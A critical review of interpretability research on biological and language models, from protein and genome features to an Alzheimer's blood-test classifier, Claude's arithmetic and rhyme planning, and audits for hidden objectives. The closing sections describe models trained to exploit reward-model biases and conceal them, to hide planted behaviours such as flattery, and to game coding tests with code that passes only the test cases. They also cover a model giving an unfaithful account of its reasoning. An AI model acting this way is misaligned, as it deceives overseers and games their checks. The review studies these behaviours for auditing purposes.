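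Many of the features were also specific to a protein family. One was strongly active only in the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down certain antibiotics, and barely active in similar helices elsewhere. Such a feature could have a large coefficient just because its family is stable. The number of family-specific features rose when Adams and colleagues made the codes sparser or the dictionary larger, so the number partly depends on the SAE's settings.

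*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features that correlate with high melting temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features track known stabilising factors, including disulfide bonds, which link two parts of the chain. Others point to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. The known factors make the whole list more credible, but researchers still need to measure the effect of each new candidate separately.

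### Evo 2: exons, introns and viral DNA

In the 2025 preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained genome models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The larger one learned from 9.3 trillion bases of DNA from all domains of life. They trained an SAE on layer 26, using activations for a billion bases split evenly between organisms with and without a cell nucleus. To interpret it, they searched for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a known property than elsewhere. The SAE learned without labels, but they used labels to choose which features to report.

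In humans and many other organisms, the coding parts of a gene, called exons, alternate with stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. Brixi and colleagues found one feature for coding regions, another for introns, a third for the first bases after an intron, and a fourth for the last base before one. The coding feature was also active in bacterial genes. They report that the features successfully mapped the exons and introns of the woolly mammoth genome. That genome was not in the training data, though mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

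Researchers have examined f/19746, the feature for viral DNA, more closely. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Brixi and colleagues report that the feature was active on the labelled prophages in the *E. coli* genome, including a cryptic one. It was also active in a CRISPR array, where bacteria store short pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences.

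Brixi and colleagues then replaced the spacers with scrambled ones, and the feature stayed active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages instead of having memorised particular phage sequences. That seems right, but the result also weakens the evidence from the real spacers. A scrambled spacer contains no phage sequence, so the feature must have been responding to the surrounding array. Its activity on a real spacer therefore does not show that the model detected viral DNA in it. Scrambling a whole prophage in place would show whether the feature depends more on the sequence in prophages than in spacers.

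The feature was also active in regions that geNomad, a program for finding viral DNA, had not marked. Some of these regions contained genes typical of prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. Other mobile DNA also carries integrase genes, so these genes alone don't show that geNomad missed a prophage.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, the feature had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's embeddings scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79.

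The single feature performed nearly as well as a trained classifier, so it must carry much of what Evo 2 encodes about prophages. But geNomad did better than both, so a region that only the feature marks is probably more likely to be a false positive than a prophage that the other methods missed.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 unlabelled regions that at least two genome models in their benchmark had flagged, so the candidates did not come specifically from the SAE feature. After reviewing each region's genes by hand, they judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a phage, looked like other mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be phages. Even among regions flagged by ten or more models, fewer than half were likely phages. The 22 likely cases still suggest that the reference labels are incomplete, so all the accuracy scores may be slightly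 too low.

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether simple sequence statistics could explain the classifiers' results. Phage and bacterial DNA can differ in the proportion of the bases G and C, so they shuffled each sequence, which keeps this proportion but destroys everything else. The classifiers' scores fell to between 0 and 0.13, so they depend on much more than this proportion. Similarly, a protein feature might only track which amino acid is present. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) controls for this in its analysis of ESMFold, a network that predicts protein structures.

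### Gene-expression models

Simon and Zou, Adams and colleagues, and Brixi and colleagues report no laboratory confirmation of a proposal that came from a dictionary feature. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the journal version of the Evo 2 study, reports experimental validation, but of DNA that the model generated to have chosen patterns of accessibility (how open the DNA is to other molecules). For gene-expression models, researchers can compare features with the results of large existing sets of experiments in which biologists changed one gene and measured the rest.

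Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, made this comparison in Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity measurements from about 30 million cells each. Both models take a list of the genes active in one cell as input, and each gene has its own activation. He trained a TopK SAE on every layer, with 4,608 features per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT.

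To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases more than expected by chance. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features and 29% to 34% of scGPT's matched at least one group. Clear examples include features for cell division and DNA repair. But genes that are active together often belong to the same pathway, so clustering the raw measurements would probably give many matches too.

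Nearly all the unlabelled features tended to be active together with labelled ones, but Kendiukhov cautions that this may not mean they represent related biology. He had sorted the features in each Geneformer layer into only 6 to 12 clusters, which covered at least 96% of them, so almost any feature would share a cluster with labelled ones. He concludes that most unlabelled features are not random noise, but that nobody has shown them to be biologically meaningful.

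He is less cautious about superposition. In Geneformer, 99.8% of features had no close match among the 50 main directions of variance in their layer, which he takes as confirmation of massive superposition. But with thousands of features and only 50 directions, nearly all the features would lack a close match even without superposition.

Kendiukhov then removed 50 labelled features from one Geneformer layer, one at a time. For the median feature, the effect on genes in its labelled group was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. Some of this specificity follows from the test's design, because removing a feature directly changes only the genes where it is active, and he had chosen its label from the genes where it was most active. The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, or no specificity, but there he had to use a placeholder value for every gene's activity.

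Kendiukhov also ran a more demanding test, comparing the features with experiments in which biologists had used CRISPRi to reduce the activity of one gene at a time in cells. Some of these genes encode transcription factors, which are proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. The database TRRUST lists many of their known targets. At least one Geneformer feature changed for 92 of 100 genes, but the changed features corresponded to the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them.

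The first dictionary was trained on a single line of leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 of the 48 transcription factors passed, but they included none of the original three, so some or all of these successes may be due to chance. He concludes that Geneformer encodes which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which, and that this limitation comes from the model rather than the dictionary.

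The second half of that conclusion is less certain. A model that encodes regulation might still fail this test, because on average only 2.5 features changed per gene, he used 20 altered cells for each gene, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets. Running the same test on the raw measurements from the altered cells would help. If the known targets stood out there for most transcription factors, either the model or the dictionary had lost the information. If they stood out for only about three, the test would be too weak to show whether the model encodes regulation.

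A companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), supports Kendiukhov's view of the models without using a dictionary. It examined whether attention between genes in Geneformer and scGPT reveals which genes regulate which. According to Kendiukhov's summary, simple statistics about individual genes predicted regulation better than attention did, and adding attention scores to those statistics did not improve the predictions. The two studies agree that these models' internal activity offers little help in working out gene regulation, but they are not fully independent because they used some of the same cells and experiments.

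## A blood test model for Alzheimer's disease

Kendiukhov could compare Geneformer's features with experiments in which biologists had altered one gene at a time. No comparable experiments exist for the DNA in an Alzheimer's patient's blood, so researchers can check a model against little more than each person's diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a different kind of check on a network that detects the disease from blood. Working with Prima Mente, the AI neuroscience company that built the network, Goodfire formed a hypothesis about which property of the DNA the network relied on and tested that property on people from a separate study.

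Doctors already have other blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the US regulator has cleared four since May 2025. These tests measure proteins, and WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that one of them detects the disease's typical amyloid changes with more than 90% accuracy. But protein tests give little information about which cells are dying, and DNA might provide it.

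### What DNA fragments can reveal

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it is known as cell-free DNA. Enzymes cut it into short pieces, and most pieces disappear within about half an hour. Only a small share comes from the brain. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* (Pollard, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 2% comes from neurons.

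One informative property of a fragment is its methylation, the pattern of methyl groups on its DNA. Methyl groups are small chemical tags that cells attach to cytosine, one of the four DNA bases. Different types of cell have different patterns, so the pattern on a fragment can indicate which type of cell it came from.

Another is its length. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins to form units called nucleosomes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) explains that about 147 base pairs wrap around each protein core, and another protein stabilises about 20 more. The proteins shield this DNA from the enzymes, so the most common fragment is about 167 base pairs long. Lengths vary with how tightly the cell had packed its DNA, which enzymes cut it, and how the cell died. Fragments from tumours tend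 to be shorter, and researchers already use length to help detect cancer.

### Pleiades and the classifier

Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) introduced the network, Pleiades, in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. Goodfire studied the version with 7 billion parameters. It reads DNA as a sequence of bases, with extra tokens to mark methyl groups. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens, first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Neither task used diagnoses, so Pleiades needed a separate classifier to detect disease.

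Prima Mente trained the classifier on samples from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. Prima Mente started with more than 30 billion fragments and kept those that overlapped regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades turned each fragment into an activation. The classifier combined the activations within each region into one vector, combined the region vectors into a single vector for the person, and used that vector to predict the diagnosis.

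The independent test used another 25 people, from a cohort called OPTIMA. They differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and laboratories may also have collected and sequenced their samples differently.

All 30 billion fragments come from 81 people, so the classifier had only 81 diagnoses to learn from. Any accidental difference between the two groups could appear in millions of fragments.

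### Probes and nine dictionary features

Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. The classifier therefore had access to methylation and length, but the probes could not show which of them it used.

To find out, Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier work on cell-free DNA in Alzheimer's disease had focused on it. Prima Mente had also chosen the regions for their methylation.

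Here the dictionary changed the researchers' view of which known property mattered most. It didn't reveal an unfamiliar concept, because Goodfire had already trained a probe for length. Removing the probe directions for length and methylation one at a time might have led to the same conclusion without a dictionary.

The nine features may correlate with fragment length partly because they respond to methylation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. Comparing fragments of equal length but different methylation would help separate the two effects.

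Goodfire also projected the fragment activations into three dimensions using principal component analysis. Fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and the researchers measured its curvature at each length. They suggest that Pleiades devotes extra capacity to lengths with biological significance, particularly 147 and 167 base pairs. The evidence for this is weak. They report minimum curvature at 167 in their results section but describe curvature peaks at both lengths in their discussion. Curvature also doesn't measure how precisely a network encodes length. A better measure would be the distance between the activations for neighbouring lengths, compared with the spread among fragments of the same length.

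### Distilling the finding into a simple model

The SAE describes single fragments, but a diagnosis depends on how the classifier combines millions of them. Knowing that length matters doesn't show whether the classifier compares average lengths, counts very short fragments, or does something else. Goodfire therefore tried to distil the finding into a model simple enough for people to read.

For each of 354 regions, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments within particular size ranges. This gave 354 × 7 = 2,478 candidate measures. They used them in a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that a person has the disease from

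log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c*₀ + Σ *cⱼ* *mⱼ*

where *mⱼ* is the value of measure *j* and *cⱼ* its learned coefficient.

With 81 people and 2,478 measures, some measures will separate patients from controls by chance. To choose among the measures, Goodfire drew 100 bootstrap samples, each picked at random from the people in the training group, with repeats allowed. It kept the 11 measures that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. Many of the 11 measured the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core.

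This procedure removes measures that depend on one or two unusual people, but it is less effective against chance patterns across the whole group. The bootstrap samples all come from the same 81 people, so most of them would repeat such a pattern. Even if none of the 2,478 measures were related to the disease, we would still expect about five to separate 40 patients from 41 controls with an AUROC of at least 0.7, in either direction. The model's strong performance on its training group is therefore weak evidence, and the result depends on its performance on the other 25 people.

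### What 25 people can show

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the 25 people included 12 patients and 13 controls, for example, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model scored the patient higher in about 122 of them.

Goodfire also put measures of methylation through the same selection procedure, along with estimates of how much DNA came from each type of cell. The results on the independent cohort were as follows:

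| Measures in the model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length only just excludes 0.5. The data are compatible with anything from a test barely better than guessing to one that is nearly perfect. By a standard approximation, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would require about 160 patients and 160 controls.

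The comparison with methylation is even less certain, because the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. The difference could still be real, but if the two scores had come from separate groups of people, a gap of at least 0.23 would arise about one time in six even when the true scores were equal. Both models scored the same 25 people, so comparing their errors directly could give a clearer answer, but Goodfire reports only the separate intervals.

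Goodfire says the other measures add to the signal from fragment length. The data can't establish this either, because performance rises from 0.78 to 0.84 and the intervals overlap almost completely.

Pollard and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss methylation. They used methylation in 137 blood samples to estimate how much DNA came from particular kinds of neuron, and the combined estimates separated the diagnostic groups with an AUROC above 0.85. That score comes from a single cohort, whereas Goodfire's 0.55 comes from an independent one, so the two aren't comparable. But Pollard and colleagues used a different sequencing method and different regions of the genome, so Goodfire's low score may reflect the particular methylation measures it used rather than methylation in general.

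Even an AUROC of 0.78 would be modest for a screening test. If the scores of patients and healthy people followed bell curves of equal width, one cut-off would correctly classify about 71% of each group. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them with the disease, the test would flag 71 patients and about 261 healthy people, so roughly four out of five positive results would be wrong.

### Does Pleiades rely on fragment length?

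The simple model tests whether fragment length predicts the disease. It doesn't directly test whether Pleiades uses fragment length, because a logistic regression could pick up a signal that Pleiades doesn't use. The 11 measures also didn't come straight from the nine features. Goodfire chose the candidates partly because earlier studies had linked short fragments to other diseases, and the size ranges follow known nucleosome biology.

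Attribution is the main evidence that Pleiades uses length, but the attribution estimates need to be checked by ablation. If they are right, removing the nine features should lower the classifier's accuracy more than removing nine others of similar strength and frequency. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, lists ablation of the main signals as a step in the project, but the research report gives no results from it.

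Researchers could also test without the SAE whether the classifier relies on fragment length. Within each region, they could select fragments so that every person has the same distribution of lengths, then rerun the original classifier. If it relies on differences in length, its accuracy should fall much more than it does when the same number of fragments is removed at random.

To find out whether the simple model works like Pleiades, they could compare the two models' predictions for each person. If both models use the same signal, they should tend to misclassify the same people. Comparing overall accuracy would be less informative, and the published figures don't allow it. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports an 89% success rate for Pleiades on early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease together, without explaining how Prima Mente calculated it.

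### Disease or sample handling?

Even if Pleiades does rely on fragment length, the difference in length could come from how people collected the blood, because cell-free DNA is easy to disturb. Liu and colleagues explain that the type of tube and the delay before processing both affect fragment lengths. In one common type of tube, white blood cells break open during a delay and add their own DNA. According to *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy* (2026), repeated freezing and thawing breaks down fragments shorter than 150 base pairs, which is close to the range Goodfire's model uses most. *The ctDNA Paradigm* (2026) adds that burst red blood cells can also change fragmentation patterns.

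Even a meal can change the mix of fragment lengths. Liu and colleagues describe a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments relative to long ones rose half an hour after eating, then fell below its earlier level by two hours. If patients and controls tended to give blood at different times of day, a model might detect who had recently eaten.

Goodfire tried to reduce such problems by replacing each measure with its rank among the regions in the same person. If a delay made every region's fragments longer by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same. But a disturbance may affect some regions more than others. Suppose one region has 100 fragments, 20 of them short, and another has 50, 11 of them short. The second ranks higher, with 22% against 20%. If broken white blood cells add 20 long fragments to each region, the first region's share falls to 16.7% and the second's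 to 15.7%, so the order reverses.

The independent cohort is a better safeguard, since an accident in the first study is unlikely to recur in the second. But it wouldn't help if patients and controls differed in the same way in both studies, for example if patients gave blood at a clinic and healthy volunteers gave it elsewhere. Goodfire reports that patients and controls in the first study were similar in age and sex, but doesn't report a similar check for sample handling. Such checks can be difficult to make afterwards. Pollard and colleagues spread their samples randomly across sequencing runs, but could not find out where the patients' samples had been collected.

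Goodfire also tested its final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). The researchers interpret this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. The result suggests that the classifier isn't detecting neurodegeneration in general, but a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's studies would also fail on Parkinson's samples. It would be more informative to collect and process blood from Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients in the same way, then see whether the classifier can distinguish the two groups.

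### From a predictor to a cause

A real biological difference could still be a consequence of the disease rather than a cause. Dying neurons might release unusual DNA fragments, or Alzheimer's disease might change how people eat or which medicines they take, which could affect DNA from the rest of the body. A diagnostic test can use any reliable consequence, but a treatment needs a target that contributes to the disease, and neither attribution nor logistic regression can identify one.

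Goodfire looked for a biological connection in the genes within 10,000 base pairs of the informative regions. Some are known risk genes for Alzheimer's disease, and others have a plausible link to it. However, the 354 regions came from cell types that Prima Mente had chosen for their relevance to the disease, so one might find such genes near almost any selection of them. Comparing the selected regions with random sets from the same 354 would show whether such genes are unusually common near them. The researchers say they have not established whether the regions control these genes or have any causal role.

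To investigate causes, researchers could follow healthy people for years and see whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear. That would establish which comes first, though something else could still cause both. Researchers could then alter a suspected process in cells in the laboratory and measure the effect on the fragments and on signs of disease.

### Novelty and validation

Two papers from 2025 had already linked Alzheimer's disease to differences in DNA fragmentation, although Goodfire calls fragment length a new class of biomarker for the disease and says that earlier literature had not tied the two together. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which patients had less DNA than healthy older people at two of the usual fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs, despite a similar total amount. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease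 Genetic Research* also mentions differences in fragmentation and suggests using them for diagnosis. Goodfire's more specific contribution was to measure fragment lengths region by region, build a classifier from them and test it on a second cohort.

The finding fits the weaker meaning of "unknown" that Peng and colleagues proposed, since the researchers knew about fragment length but didn't expect it to be the answer. Someone familiar with cancer research might have tried the same measures without studying Pleiades. Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. That description is reasonable, but one case isn't enough to tell how much time the method saves or how often it misleads researchers.

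The research report calls the work an early proof of concept. It says that the groups were small and came from a limited population, and that fragment length might reflect an artefact of data collection instead of the disease. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page makes a stronger claim, calling the work the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente is its customer.

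*Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, since published at the peer-reviewed conference ICML 2026, presents Pleiades and its use on cell-free DNA, but its abstract doesn't mention Alzheimer's disease or the fragment length finding. Goodfire says tests in larger cohorts are under way and a publication will follow. GEN reports that Prima Mente is also running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK, along with long-term studies that include blood and brain tissue. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed report of the fragment length finding, no independent replication and no result from a larger cohort.

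## Language models: arithmetic, rhyme and a planted objective

People learn an algorithm for addition at school, whereas no such algorithm exists for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. To add 36 and 59, one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. A language model could reach 95 by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Most of them work at Anthropic, which built the model.

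Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to later features or to the next word. The graph describes a substitute for the model, which copies the attention patterns from the original run and uses "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

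### Two paths to 95

There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run every sum through the model and plot where each feature was active. The plots exposed labelling mistakes. The researchers had interpreted one feature as "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths:

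- The first estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The second works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Both paths raise the score of 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be wrong by 3 without affecting the answer, because the next candidate, 85, is 7 away. The procedure doesn't need to carry a 1, since the estimate supplies the tens digit. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition as a similar combination of partial answers.

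The features for pairs of digits have a mathematical explanation. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is positive. If the inputs describe *a* and *b* separately, the total has the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] > 0

The same four terms also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be positive too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature that is active for only one sum therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs can provide.

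When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as one would expect if it kept the tens digit and took the last digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. Suppressing the last-digit features mostly left the size path intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the exact answers.

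A more specific test used text without a plus sign. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the features' labels are correct.

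### The model's account of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. The graph is incomplete, so the model could still have a carrying step that the graph doesn't show. But Lindsey and colleagues plausibly suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through a separate adjustment of its weights.

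They found a related mismatch when they asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't do directly, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division moved the response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to fit them. A model's description of its own method is therefore a poor substitute for a reference algorithm, even when the method it describes would solve the problem correctly.

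### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

There is no standard procedure for writing a rhyming line. Readers can check whether the last word rhymes, but a model could have chosen that word in at least two ways. It might write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the last word first and write the rest of the line to lead to it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised that word's score at the end of the line. The researchers had initially expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

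Several experiments supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the edit affected the last word only if they made it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed how the line led up to its ending.

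Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In the examples they print, the new endings generally don't rhyme with the first line, so the added feature was strong enough to override the rhyme. One line they count as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

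The suppression experiment is better evidence of planning than these additions, because it removed a feature that the model had activated by itself. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. Nobody can tell which without an independent record of how the model writes a line.

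### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them what they considered satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They say that even in those cases, their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 22%, and the researchers had to group related features by hand to make the graphs readable.

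The graphs also take attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified that option.

Some tests of the graphs could not have failed. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not rename a feature to suit the result.

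### A hidden objective with a known answer

With the rhyme, the researchers had to develop and test their own explanation. Another approach is to plant an objective in a model and see whether other people can find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They worked with reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may have biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and a language model can exploit them to get higher scores.

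Lindsey and colleagues write that the training text included an account of a fictional Oxford study that listed such biases. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to please reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

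The people who trained the model knew its objective, but the investigators didn't, so the investigators faced much the same problem as someone examining an ordinary model. The trainers could then mark the investigators' conclusions right or wrong, which isn't possible when a model acquires an objective by accident. But knowing what the model was trained to pursue didn't tell the trainers which features or connections produce the behaviour, so they couldn't check conclusions about those in the same way.

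*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't measure what an SAE added, because the count applies to whole investigations. The training text described the biases in plain words, so anyone able to search it could have found a strong clue without examining any features.

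Finding the objective by questioning the model is harder, because training discouraged the model from admitting it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public copy of the model and its training data. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, attempts to expose the copy's objective through conversation alone fail, so other researchers can use the copy to test whether access to the activations helps.

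### Finding the objective in the features

Lindsey and colleagues examined the original model with a new transcoder of 10 million features. They trained the transcoder on the kind of text used in the model's first stage of training, including the fictional study, but not on conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to text about the study or its list of biases.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, both as conversations with an assistant and as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations but in only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features linked to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain texts. The concept of these biases had apparently become attached to the model's role as an assistant, whatever the subject.

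To find out whether the model used the features, the researchers suppressed them and measured how often three biased behaviours occurred:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The last two percentages come from 50 samples of a reply about law schools. In a fourth case, the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The bias features contributed only weakly, and stronger connections ran directly from features for other ingredients to "chocolate". Training had directly rewarded this bias, among others, and had evidently created a separate habit for it. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

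These results are good evidence that the features influence the behaviour, but they don't show that an investigator would have found those features. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective and what the fictional study said. Someone without that knowledge would have had to notice one feature among 10 million and recognise its significance. Its activity in every conversation would have been a useful clue, but many harmless features for the conversation format are probably active in every conversation too.

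### SAEs compared with other auditing tools

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Developers have therefore begun using AI agents as investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one of these agents uncovered a planted objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on a much larger scale.

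They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

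The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied text openings, had the target complete them without the usual conversation format, and gave the agent all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three needed access to the target's activations.

The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the target and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this tool gave little benefit for any type of target. It helped most clearly on a model sceptical of AI regulation, where successes rose from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. Features for AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about those subjects. Three other tools did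 better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so even this result may slightly overstate the SAE tool's benefit.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An investigator better at forming hypotheses might have learned more from the same features.

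The SAE may have been a handicap. It came from Goodfire's public release for Llama 3.3 70B, which predates the planted behaviours, so it may lack features for patterns that the new training created. By contrast, the transcoder that revealed the reward-model feature was trained on the altered model. *AuditBench* is therefore a fair test of adding an existing SAE to an agent's tools, but a less conclusive test of dictionary learning in general.

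SAEs look more useful when the only alternative is to question the model directly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. Asking for the word never worked, and deliberately misleading prompts worked at most 17.5% of the time. Methods that used the model's activations, including one based on an SAE, had some success, but another language model could also work out the word from the hints alone.

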